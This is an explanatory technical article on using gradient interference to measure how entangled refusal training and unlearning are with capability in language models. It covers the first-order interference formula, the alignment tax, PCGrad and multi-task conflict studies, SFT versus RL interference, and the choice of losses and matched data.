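# Gradient interference as a measure of how entangled safety is with capability in language models

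## Background: gradients, interference and what it means for safety to be separable

Gradient interference is the first-order effect of a training step for one objective on a neural network's performance at another. Researchers in continual learning, where a network must learn a series of tasks without losing earlier ones, use it to explain forgetting. Language model safety researchers have applied the same calculation to making a model safe and keeping it capable. Safety here means how a model handles harmful requests, chiefly whether it refuses them, and capability means performance on useful tasks such as reasoning, coding and benign science. If the two objectives push the model in opposite directions, improving one harms the other. Some researchers treat the size of that opposition as a sign of how separable safety and capability are.

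### Parameters, losses and training steps

A language model is a mathematical function that predicts text using adjustable numbers called parameters, usually billions of them. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. For a capability loss, the examples might be mathematics problems with their solutions, and the loss is high when the model gives the correct solutions little probability. For a safety loss, they might be harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. Both losses depend on the same parameters, so changing them to lower one loss can raise the other.

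The derivative of the loss with respect to one parameter is the ratio of the change in the loss to a very small change in that parameter. The gradient is the list of all these derivatives, so a model with eight billion parameters has a gradient with eight billion entries. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step moves the parameters the opposite way, by the gradient times a small positive number η, called the learning rate or step size. Training repeats this step thousands of times and computes a new gradient each time.

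### What a safety step does to capability

Suppose a developer takes one step to reduce the safety loss. Each parameter moves by −η times its entry in the safety gradient, g_safe. For small movements, the effect of each one on the capability loss is the movement times that parameter's entry in the capability gradient, g_cap. Adding these effects up over all the parameters gives the central formula:

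change in capability loss ≈ −η ⟨g_safe, g_cap⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (Singh, Dhaulakhandi et al., 2026) gives the general version with an error term of order η², so halving the step size cuts the error to about a quarter. When the inner product is negative, the right-hand side is positive and the capability loss goes up. This is called gradient conflict. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar et al., 2020) defines it as a negative cosine between the two gradients, which is equivalent.

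For a model with two parameters, let g_safe = (3, 1) and g_cap = (−1, 2). The inner product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1. With η = 0.1, the safety step moves the parameters by (−0.3, −0.1), and the capability loss rises by about 0.1. The first parameter's movement adds 0.3 to the capability loss, and the second's offsets 0.2 of that.

The same step lowers the safety loss by about 0.1 × (3² + 1²) = 1.0, so the safety loss falls by ten units for each unit the capability loss rises. The inner product is the same in both directions. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) builds this symmetry into its definitions, under which learning either of two examples helps the other if the product is positive and harms it if negative. A capability step with η = 0.1 would thus also raise the safety loss by 0.1. But it would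 lower the capability loss by only 0.5, so the damage per unit gained would be twice as high.

Dividing the inner product by the lengths of the two gradients gives their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposed) to 1 (same direction). Here the lengths are √10 and √5, and the cosine is −1/7.07, or about −0.14, so the gradients are about 98 degrees apart. Cosine similarity ignores length, so if the safety gradient were twice as long, the cosine would still be −0.14, but a step with the same η would do twice the damage.

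The formula assumes that the slope of the capability loss hardly changes over the step. If the loss curved upwards with a second derivative of 2 in every direction, the step in the example would cause a further 0.1 of damage that the formula leaves out, as much as the first-order term. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) states the same condition for its version of the formula, which can be badly wrong once the trained model has moved far from the original.

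### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the capability a model loses over a whole course of safety training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define it as the model's score on a general evaluation before safety training minus its score afterwards. In *SAVeR²*, a separate group, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), count only drops, so their tax is never negative. They also derive a tax for a single step, which to first order is again −η times the inner product of the two gradients, with the reasoning gradient in place of the capability gradient.

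The phrase "alignment tax" also has wider uses. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates lost performance from the expense of developing an aligned model and the delay before its release. Gradients are relevant only to lost performance. Leike suggests measuring that loss by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If the aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, the tax is 100%. The tax can also be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores.

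Safety fine-tuning can greatly reduce a model's general ability. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied standard safety fine-tuning to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Its average safety score rose from 67.2 to 90.6, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 59.4 to 46.3, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 87.4 to 20.8. Cai and colleagues measure this trade-off as points of general ability lost per point of safety gained. Their averages give about 1.25 for Llama, 0.86 for a Qwen model and 0.41 for a Mistral model, all trained with the same recipe.

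Sun, Zhang and colleagues treat interference as one of several sources of the tax, alongside the choice of data, badly specified objectives, poorly calibrated refusals, optimizer settings and the sensitivity of benchmarks. For example, a model that starts refusing harmless chemistry questions will score lower on a chemistry test even if its ability in chemistry is unchanged.

### Three questions about separability

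Whether safety is separable from capability depends on what a developer is trying to change. People often conflate at least three questions about separability.

One question is whether a developer can train a model to refuse without making it less able. Refusal is separable from ability if at least one method raises the refusal of harmful requests by a stated amount while lowering general scores by no more than a stated limit. If no method can do this, the two are entangled. Sun, Liu and colleagues compared methods on one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. STAR-1, an existing method based on supervised fine-tuning, raised average safety by 39 points and lowered general ability by 4.0 points. Their own method raised safety by 49 points and lowered general ability by 0.7. It also trained on reasoning problems, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Even so, a large loss of ability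 under one method is weak evidence of entanglement. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, similarly concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together but does not justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

Another question is whether a developer can remove hazardous knowledge, meaning information in the model that could help someone cause serious harm, without removing useful knowledge. Trying to do this is called unlearning, and it uses a forget set, which contains examples of the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which contains examples on which performance must hold. Hazardous knowledge is separable if a developer can raise the loss on the forget set by a stated amount without raising the loss on the retain set by more than a stated limit. This may be hard because, as *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language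 Models* (2026) points out, hazardous and benign science share vocabulary, constructions and lines of reasoning, so updates aimed at one spread to the other.

A model can refuse to answer a question and still contain the answer, so refusal is weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites work by Du and colleagues on post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from raw text. They found that the locations where a model stores facts stayed largely stable through this stage, while the internal directions associated with refusal changed substantially.

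A further question is whether either result survives later training by the developer, a customer or an attacker. Here the stated change is an amount of training on some kind of data, and the damage is how much refusal disappears or how much knowledge comes back. The roles in the formula swap, so the step is taken on the new task and the side effect is on the safety loss. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients of a user's task and of safety have a negative inner product in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. *Safety Tax* (2025) describes the cycle this can produce in reasoning models. Training for reasoning eroded safety, and safety training afterwards restored it but reduced reasoning ability.

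### Which sign means damage

Papers on refusal and papers on unlearning often give the sign of the inner product opposite meanings. For refusal, the developer minimises the safety loss and wants the capability loss to stay low, so a negative inner product means damage. In the simplest kind of unlearning, the developer raises the forget loss by stepping along its gradient instead of against it. This removes the minus sign from the formula, so the retain loss changes by about +η ⟨g_forget, g_retain⟩ and a positive inner product means damage. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) states that raising the forget loss also raises the retain loss, to first order, whenever the cosine between the two gradients is above zero.

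The numbers from the worked example show the reversal. If (3, 1) were the forget gradient and (−1, 2) the retain gradient, a step of 0.1 up the forget loss would lower the retain loss by 0.1, so "conflict" between these two losses helps unlearning. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for ordinary training on retain data. This training raises the forget loss, as the developer wants, when the inner product is negative, and lowers it when the product is positive.

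Some definitions include a sign change. The "G-effect" of Wang and colleagues multiplies the gradient of the retain loss by the gradient of the objective that the unlearning method minimises. If the method raises the forget loss, this objective is the negative of the forget loss, so damage is again negative. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) defines interference with a minus sign, so damage is positive even when the training step lowers a loss.

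| Quantity | Training step | Sign that means damage |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨g_safe, g_cap⟩ | lowers the safety loss | negative |
| ⟨g_forget, g_retain⟩ | raises the forget loss | positive |
| Retaining G-effect (Wang and colleagues) | lowers the unlearning objective | negative |
| Interference in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* | lowers the loss on another sample | positive |

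Whichever convention is used, the loss that should stay low goes up if its gradient has a positive inner product with the actual change in the parameters.

### From interference to entanglement

The case for treating interference as a measure of entanglement rests on how much a developer must give up to avoid damaging capability. Gradient projection removes from one gradient the component that lies along another. In the worked example, it changes the safety gradient from (3, 1) to (2.8, 1.4), which is at a right angle to the capability gradient. A step of 0.1 against this new direction leaves the capability loss unchanged to first order and lowers the safety loss by 0.98, compared with 1.0 before projection, so the developer loses 2% of the safety progress. With a cosine of −0.9, the developer would lose 81%. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* derives a similar relation for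 unlearning, in which the lost progress depends only on the angle and is negligible near a right angle. *How Hard Can It Be?* relates the inner product to the minimum damage to retained performance for a specified amount of forgetting, which is very close to the definition of separability for hazardous knowledge. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) locates entanglement in the part of the forget update that lies in the space spanned by the retain gradients.

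There is also experimental evidence that some kind of entanglement makes unlearning do more damage to what a model should retain. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models on Wikipedia so that biology was separated from other subjects to different degrees, then unlearned biology from each. For the same rise in forget loss, two of the three unlearning methods did about a quarter as much damage to retained subjects in the most disentangled models as in the most entangled one. With the third method, the damage was only a little smaller. But they measured entanglement in the models' internal activations, so the results don't show whether gradients would rank the six models in the same order.

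The hypothesis is that strong interference between safety and capability gradients indicates that safety and capability are entangled, and that weak interference indicates they are separable. Either inference could be wrong. Strong interference might occur in parts of the network that matter little to performance, which is why Cai and colleagues call gradient conflict necessary but insufficient for risk. Weak interference might mean only that the safety gradient changes whether the model refuses, and hardly changes the knowledge behind the refusal.

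## Gradient conflict in multi-task learning and how well it predicts damage

The idea that opposed gradients cause poor results comes largely from multi-task learning, in which one network trains on several tasks at once. A network that labels the objects in a street scene might also learn to estimate their distance. Researchers hope that what the network learns from each task will help with the others, but the joint network sometimes does worse than separate networks would. Yu and colleagues attributed much of this to gradient conflict and proposed a remedy called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". Safety researchers have since borrowed the projection, for instance in SafeGrad, which uses it to protect a model's refusals while a customer fine-tunes the model. In later multi-task tests, gradient conflict predicted the trained network's performance poorly.

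### PCGrad step by step

At each training step, PCGrad computes a separate gradient for every task. It then goes through the tasks, and for each task i:

1. It puts the other tasks in random order.
2. For each other task j, it computes the inner product of g_i, as modified so far, with the original g_j. If the result is zero or positive, g_i stays as it is.
3. If the result is negative, it projects g_i off g_j, replacing it with g_i − (⟨g_i, g_j⟩ / ‖g_j‖²) g_j, where ‖g_j‖ is the length of g_j.

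Once every gradient has been through this, PCGrad adds them up and passes the sum to an ordinary optimizer.

In the two-parameter example, the inner product is −1 and the squared length of the capability gradient is 5, so PCGrad adds a fifth of (−1, 2) to the safety gradient (3, 1). As before, the result is (2.8, 1.4), which has 99% of the original length. PCGrad treats the tasks alike, so it also projects the capability gradient off the safety gradient, which gives (−0.7, 2.1). The two projected gradients sum to (2.1, 3.5), compared with (2, 3) without projection.

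With a step size of 0.1, the PCGrad step lowers the safety loss by 0.98 and the capability loss by 0.49, to first order. The plain sum lowers them by 0.90 and 0.40, but its step is shorter; the PCGrad step is 13% longer. A plain step of the same length as PCGrad's would lower the safety loss by 1.02 and the capability loss by 0.45, so the projection only lengthens the step and shifts some progress from safety to capability. A developer could get the same update by multiplying the safety gradient by 1.1 and the capability gradient by 1.2 before adding them. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, proved that PCGrad is in general a way of reweighting the losses, with weights that can change at every step.

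PCGrad's random task order makes no difference with two tasks. With three or more, the order affects the result, because removing a gradient's conflict with one task can bring back a conflict with another that PCGrad had already removed. If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, projection reduces both to zero and training stops. Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because gradients computed from small random batches of examples are noisy.

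Two other optimizers appear in many of the same comparisons. MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, finds the shortest weighted average of the task gradients and steps against it, which lowers every task's loss to first order if any direction can. CAGrad, or conflict-averse gradient descent, also alters each step so that training converges to a point where no direction improves every task, according to Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*

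### Three conditions for harm

Yu and colleagues do not think that conflict is harmful by itself. Even when two gradients conflict, their average is the right direction for lowering the combined loss. In their account, the trouble starts when three conditions coincide:

- The gradients point away from each other.
- One gradient is much longer than the other, so the average mostly follows one task.
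- The combined loss curves sharply upwards along the step, so a linear estimate overstates the gain on the dominant task and understates the damage to the other.

They also prove that, for two tasks, a PCGrad step ends at a combined loss no higher than an ordinary step would under certain conditions. It is sufficient that the curvature is high, the step is large enough, and the cosine between the gradients is at or below −2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²). This cosine threshold is −1 when the gradients are equally long and approaches zero as their lengths diverge. In the worked example, the threshold is about −0.94 and the cosine is −0.14, so the guarantee does not apply. At that angle, one gradient would have to be about 14 times as long as the other to meet the cosine condition.

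There is little direct evidence for the three conditions. Yu and colleagues built a two-parameter problem in which Adam, a standard optimizer, stalls at a point where all three hold. They then looked for the same pattern in the first 100 iterations of training a simulated robot on two tasks, reaching for a target and pressing a button. The curvature was positive and rising. When gradients conflicted, the condition on angle and length usually held until the PCGrad version began to learn the second task, and less often after that. These results fit their account, but they cover only two tasks and 100 iterations, and the experiment did not vary the three conditions separately.

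PCGrad's overall results looked much stronger. It solved all ten tasks on one robot benchmark and about 70% of the fifty tasks on a larger one, while ordinary joint training learned fewer than half of the tasks on either. These results would be expected if conflict was the main obstacle.

### Does removing conflict help?

Two studies in 2022 reran such comparisons with better-tuned baselines, and most of the advantage disappeared. Kurin and colleagues compared several specialised optimizers, including PCGrad and MGDA, with minimising the plain sum of the task losses. They let every method use standard techniques against overfitting, such as dropout, weight penalties and early stopping. On three image datasets and the two robot benchmarks, no specialised optimizer consistently beat the plain sum. They suspect that the plain sum did poorly in earlier robot experiments because earlier researchers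 had not put the tasks' rewards on a common scale.

Training with the plain sum was also much faster, since it needs only one gradient per step. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with 40 attributes to predict, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data. On the fifty robot tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA each took more than a week.

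Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised optimizers helped by reducing overfitting. Two of their results count more directly against the conflict explanation. Without any protection against overfitting, training on the plain sum of the task losses quickly brought every task's training loss on CelebA close to its minimum, so conflict was not preventing the model from fitting the data. They also found that randomly deleting gradient entries regardless of sign worked about as well as GradDrop, an optimizer that randomly deletes entries to remove sign disagreements between tasks.

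Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, used a slightly different baseline, a weighted sum with fixed, tuned weights. If the losses are convex (roughly bowl-shaped), theory guarantees that no method can beat well-chosen weights. Neural network losses are not convex, so this has to be tested by experiment. Xin and colleagues trained translation models from English into French and Chinese, keeping them small so that the tasks would compete. They combined nine ways of dividing the training data between the languages with six learning rates, for 54 models in all, and plotted the best achievable trade-offs.

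The results of every specialised optimizer fell on the same curve as the results from fixed weights. The weights that PCGrad and MGDA implicitly gave each task hardly changed during most runs, so these methods in effect used a fixed weighting but needed more computation to find it. For French and Romanian, where Romanian had much less data, a fixed split of about 30 to 70 gave better test results than any of the specialised methods.

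Xin and colleagues also explain how uneven tuning could have produced the earlier gains. Published error rates for PCGrad on CelebA ranged from 8.69% to 10.01%, depending on who ran it. In their own tests, the weighted sum had an error of 9.23%, PCGrad 9.35% and MGDA 9.53%, and the learning rate and weight penalty mattered much more than the method. Tuning a new method more carefully than the baseline can easily produce an improvement of this size.

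Still, both studies tested a remedy based on gradient conflict. Conflict might reliably predict which tasks performance will drop on, even though projection does little to prevent the drop.

### Does conflict predict poor results?

In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) trained networks on the plain average of the task losses. In each pass through the data, they recorded the percentage of pairs of task gradients that conflicted, meaning their cosine similarity was negative. On CelebA, treating each attribute as a task gives 780 pairs. They repeated the measurement with three learning rates, three network depths and three widths, with and without PCGrad. They also counted conflicts on DomainNet, which contains images in six visual styles such as photographs and sketches, and on Taskonomy, which contains indoor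 scenes with several properties to predict.

Very high rates of gradient conflict coincided with poor model performance, for instance early in training. Below that level, the rate had little relation to performance, and conflicts often became more common towards the end of training while the loss kept falling. Royer and colleagues show this with curves and do not give a correlation coefficient, so the finding is a judgement based on the shape of those curves.

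One reason to expect more conflict late in training is that the task gradients must add up to zero at a minimum of the summed loss. With two tasks, either both gradients are zero or they point in exactly opposite directions, so the gradients of two tasks at their best compromise can have a cosine of −1. Likewise, if a developer has already balanced safety against capability in a language model, opposed gradients might show only that neither can improve further from the model's current parameters without making the other worse.

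On Taskonomy, changing the learning rate also produced about 27 times as much variance in the rate of conflict as changing the network's width, even though the network's size had a large effect on whether joint training helped or hurt. The measure did better on DomainNet, where quick drawings conflicted unusually often with the other styles and also combined unusually badly with photographs. Comparing conflict between pairs of tasks under one fixed set-up may therefore be more useful than tracking total conflict over time.

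Royer and colleagues also retested the remedies for gradient conflict. On DomainNet with a small network, the plain average reached 46.8% accuracy and weights from an automated search reached 48.0%, while PCGrad and CAGrad both reached 42.8%. PCGrad and CAGrad were designed for different tasks on the same images, a setup that CelebA has but DomainNet lacks. On CelebA, all four approaches scored between 91.1% and 91.3%.

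Mueller and colleagues tested prediction more directly. They took three classification tasks from CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, and trained each alongside many random selections of other tasks, for totals of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks. For each run they measured the cosine between the target task's gradient and the combined gradient, averaged over 200 batches, and treated a lower cosine as more conflict. Runs with more conflict tended to show several signs of worse optimization, such as a loss that rises more sharply around the solution. But conflict had very little correlation with accuracy on new images. For the task of classifying fish, the selection with the most conflict gave the highest test accuracy.

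Their other experiments suggest why. When joint and separate training had reached the same training loss on a task, their test accuracy already differed, often within a few passes through the data. For example, training on pictures of clothing alongside more of the same data improved test accuracy, while training alongside clothing pictures with scrambled labels reduced it. In both cases the gap opened long before the training loss reached its minimum. So making the training loss harder to reduce is not the only way joint training affects test accuracy.

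These results don't contradict the first-order formula, which predicts how one small step changes the loss on given examples, not how thousands of steps change a benchmark score. The experiments also differ from most safety training because they train on all the tasks jointly. Every step includes a gradient from each task, so later steps can repair damage done by earlier ones. Fine-tuning a finished model only on refusals doesn't provide this repair, so the conflict might matter more there.

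### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, science, logic and coding, one subject at a time. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce solutions written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and learns from a reward for each.

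Supervised training on one subject raised accuracy in that subject by 4.0 percentage points on average and lowered it in the others by 5.1. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy in the target subject by 6.8 points and in the others by 2.3. The contrast was greatest for science, where supervised training raised the science score from 34.9% to 43.5% but cut the logic score from 31% to 10%. Reinforcement learning on science raised the science score to 48.5% and left the logic score at 31%.

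Zhu and colleagues then compared the total parameter changes from training on each subject. Between subjects, the changes from supervised learning had cosines of roughly 0.1 to 1 in magnitude, and a few pairs, such as mathematics and coding, had negative cosines. The changes from reinforcement learning had cosines of around 0.00001, about what two random directions would have in a model of this size. These cosines compare whole courses of training rather than gradients at one point, but the gradients showed a similar contrast, with cosines of about 0.1 for supervised learning and 0.001 for reinforcement learning.

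They also added up the changes from separately trained models. Adding four changes from reinforcement learning raised the base model's average score by 6.6 points, compared with 9.3 points for specialist models each tested on its own subject. Adding the changes from supervised training lowered it by 9.2 points.

#### The zero-sum argument

Their explanation starts from how GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, turns rewards into a gradient. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, here 16. The algorithm gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantages in a group therefore add up to zero. Each answer also has a vector pointing in the direction that would make it more likely. The gradient is the average of these vectors after each is multiplied by its answer's advantage.

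Because the advantages add up to zero, anything that all the vectors have in common cancels. Suppose a model has three parameters and writes two answers to a mathematics question, a correct one with the vector (10, 1, 0) and a wrong one with (10, −1, 0). The advantages are 1 and −1, so the average is (0, 1, 0). If the answers to a coding question have the vectors (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1), the average is (0, 0, 1), and its cosine with the mathematics average is 0. Supervised training on the two correct answers would instead use (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.99.

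Zhu and colleagues use this to derive an upper limit on the inner product between two tasks' gradients. For supervised learning, the limit depends on the vectors' full lengths, which they measured at about 7. For reinforcement learning, it depends only on how much the vectors vary within a group, which was about 0.01.

The cancellation is exact, but it doesn't prove that the remainders are orthogonal, because two short vectors have a small inner product whatever the angle between them. To conclude that they are orthogonal, Zhu and colleagues assume that the remainders for different tasks are independent random vectors, which are nearly always close to orthogonal in very high dimensions. This assumption could fail if, for example, longer answers earned higher rewards in both mathematics and coding, since both remainders would then probably contain a common push towards length.

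The size of the changes, rather than their angle, might also explain much of the result. The supervised changes were about 250 times as large as those from reinforcement learning, so at the same angle they would do about 250 times the damage, to first order. The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the two methods used different training data and the supervised learning rate was about three times as high.

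#### What follows for reading a cosine

A positive cosine does not rule out interference between two tasks. All six pairs of subjects showed a drop in at least one direction after supervised training, although some drops were within the margin of error. Only a few pairs had opposed changes, so some of the harm almost certainly occurred in pairs whose changes pointed partly the same way. Zhu and colleagues treat any large overlap as interference, but under the first-order formula, a step along a shared direction should help both tasks.

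Overshooting may explain how training on science can hurt logic performance even when both kinds of training change the model in similar directions. Suppose that training on logic would move a single parameter x from 0 to 1, where the logic loss (x − 1)² is lowest, and that training on science would move it to 4. The two changes have a cosine of 1, but the science training raises the logic loss from 1 to 9. Another possibility is that the logic loss improved while the benchmark score fell, because a model could get better at predicting a teacher's logic solutions while getting worse at reaching correct answers of its own.

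Interference depends on the training setup as well as the tasks. Even within supervised learning, training on the four subjects one after another lowered scores by an average of 23.1% relative to the base model, whereas mixing the subjects together raised scores by 7.4%. So gradient conflict or a loss of ability under a single setup is weak evidence of entanglement.

Reinforcement learning on one subject may sometimes harm performance on another. Zhu and colleagues cite other studies in which it did, and they themselves trained only on reasoning subjects and did not test refusals.

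## Taking the measurement: objectives, data, parameters and baselines

To measure interference, a researcher picks a model, a set of safety examples and a set of capability examples, averages the gradient of each loss over its examples, and computes the cosine similarity between the two averages. The result depends on the losses, texts and model weights used, and a small cosine may be mostly noise.

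The cosine between two gradients also depends on the checkpoint, the saved state of the model at some point in training. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a single parameter θ and two losses, (θ − 10)² and θ². At θ = −20, raising θ lowers both losses, so the cosine is 1. At θ = 5, raising θ lowers the first loss but increases the second, so the cosine is −1. To predict what safety training will do, it makes sense to measure the cosine at the checkpoint where that training would start and at a few points along the way.

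### Choosing the losses

Benchmark accuracy has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no answers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues therefore use a differentiable loss as a stand-in for general ability. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a correct written answer. Cross-entropy also depends on the wording of the answer, so it can change differently from the benchmark score.

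Cross-entropy on written refusals is a useful safety objective because many developers train on exactly this loss, so its gradient is the one they would follow. But it rewards only the refusals in the dataset. If a model already refuses in other words, much of the gradient will push it toward the dataset's style.

In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) prefer a loss based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The loss compares the model's predictions on safety examples with those of the original safety-trained model, token by token. It takes every possible next token into account, including alternative ways of refusing.

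#### Why the gradient can vanish

The KL loss has a gradient of exactly zero when the model is still identical to its reference. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) gives the gradient as −E[∇ log π(a)], where π(a) is the current model's probability for token a and the average is over tokens drawn from the reference model. If the two models are the same, the average is

Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0,

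because the probabilities always add up to one.

For example, suppose a model starts its answer with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and a single parameter controls the log-odds of "Sorry". Raising this parameter increases the log-probability of "Sorry" at a rate of 0.1 and lowers that of "Sure" at a rate of 0.9. Weighted by the model's probabilities, these rates average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Cross-entropy on "Sorry" has a gradient of −0.1 at the same point.

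The cosine with a zero vector is undefined, and any value a computer returns for it is rounding error. Measuring after the model has moved creates a different problem. Near the reference, the KL loss is about ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, where Δθ is the change in the parameters and F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to movement in each direction. The gradient of this expression is FΔθ. After one plain gradient step on a user's task, Δθ = −η g_user, so the inner product of the two gradients is about −η g_userᵀF g_user. This is never positive, so even training on poetry would appear to conflict with safety, provided it changed the model's predictions on the safety examples at all. That does no harm in SafeGrad, which is meant to preserve the model's safety behaviour, but it makes the sign of the cosine uninformative.

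*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the zero gradient part of its theory. It assumes that the safety-trained model already gives ideal responses with exactly the right probabilities, which makes any loss of safety equal to a KL divergence. The first-order effect of every fine-tuning task on safety is then zero, and all the damage comes from curvature. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also uses a KL loss to get a zero gradient, since a leftover gradient would contaminate a measurement of curvature. To get a meaningful cosine from a KL loss, a researcher could instead measure the cosine in the model before safety training, with the safety-trained model as the reference.

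This problem also occurs, in a milder form, with any loss the model already fits well. Near a minimum, the gradients of individual examples mostly cancel, and much of what remains is sampling noise. Suppose the true average gradient has a squared length of 0.01 and the noise in a single example has a squared length of 100. Averaging over 1,000 examples reduces the noise's squared length to 0.1, which is still ten times that of the true gradient. The cosine doesn't show this because it divides by length. A chat model that already refuses nearly everything in the safety set is therefore a poor choice for this measurement, unless the set includes prompts that it should refuse but still answers.

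#### Preference losses and gradient entanglement

A preference loss uses two responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, such as a refusal and a harmful answer. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used version, the loss falls as the margin between the two responses' log-probabilities widens, measured relative to a reference model. Its gradient is −βc(g_w − g_l), where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, β is a constant and c is between 0 and 1. At the reference model c is ½, so the gradient is generally nonzero there.

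The weakness is that the loss specifies only the margin. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what one DPO step does to each response, to first order:

- change in chosen log-probability ≈ C (‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩)
- change in rejected log-probability ≈ C (⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²)

C is a positive constant that includes the step size. The change in each response's log-probability depends on the other response's gradient, and Yuan and colleagues call this dependence gradient entanglement. The aim is to raise one log-probability and lower the other, so a large positive inner product between the two gradients is harmful.

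Suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and their cosine is 0.8, so their inner product is 1.6. The refusal's log-probability changes by −0.6C and the harmful answer's by −2.4C. Both become less likely, although the margin between them grows. If the lengths are swapped, the changes are +2.4C and +0.6C, so the loss improves even though the harmful answer becomes more likely. The refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely only if the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths.

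Other margin losses give the two responses different weights, d_w and d_l. A larger d_w makes it easier to raise the chosen response but harder to lower the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues point out that both conditions hold when d_w/d_l equals ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖. In the first example, this means doubling the weight on the refusal, which changes the log-probabilities by +0.4C and −0.8C.

When Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B were trained with DPO on pairs of preferred and dispreferred summaries, the log-probabilities of both summaries tended to fall. To find out why the gradients of the two log-probabilities overlap, the small model GPT-2 was trained to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the gradients had a negative cosine similarity and the chosen response became more likely. When both responses ended with the same extra words, the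 cosine similarity was positive and grew with the number of shared words, while the chosen response became less likely. At the level of individual words, the gradients for the differing words had a negative inner product, while those for some of the shared words had cosine similarities close to 1.

A cosine over whole responses can mostly reflect shared phrasing, so it helps to also calculate it over the words that distinguish a refusal from an answer. Either cosine measures entanglement between two responses within one loss, not between safety and capability. To measure entanglement between safety and capability with a DPO loss, a researcher can use the change in capability loss, which is about C (⟨g_w, g_cap⟩ − ⟨g_l, g_cap⟩). The first term comes from promoting refusals and the second from suppressing harmful answers, so reporting them separately shows which one causes the damage.

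### Matching the text

Safety gradients are often computed on harmful prompts and capability gradients on exam questions. Cai and colleagues, for instance, compared 500 harmful prompts with 500 MMLU questions. The two sets differ in subject, format and length as well as in what the model should do, and all of these differences affect the cosine between the gradients.

A near-zero gradient cosine between harmful prompts and exam questions might mean only that they are different kinds of text. For one token and one weight matrix, the gradient is the product of an error vector, which specifies how the layer's output should change, and an activation vector, which is the layer's input. The cosine between two such gradients is the cosine between the errors times the cosine between the activations. If the errors are strongly opposed, at −0.8, but the texts produce activations with a cosine of only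 0.1, the gradients have a cosine of −0.08. With matched texts and an activation cosine of 0.9, it would be −0.72. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) derives a similar factorization for whole responses and shows that those using separate sets of hidden dimensions have a cosine near zero whether or not both are correct.

#### Matched designs

One matched design gives the same prompt two targets, a refusal and a helpful answer. This holds the prompt fixed but builds in some conflict, because making one response more likely leaves less probability for the other. In a simplified model where M next tokens are equally likely, formulas from Yuan and colleagues give the gradients of two competing tokens a cosine of −1/(M − 1), which is −1 when there are only two candidates. This negative cosine shows only that a model can't both refuse and answer the same request, not whether refusing harmful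 requests makes it less capable.

For that purpose, it is better to compare a refusal of a harmful request with an answer to a harmless request that has nearly the same wording. For hazardous knowledge, the equivalent is to compare two questions with the same format, length and technical vocabulary, only one of which asks for something dangerous.

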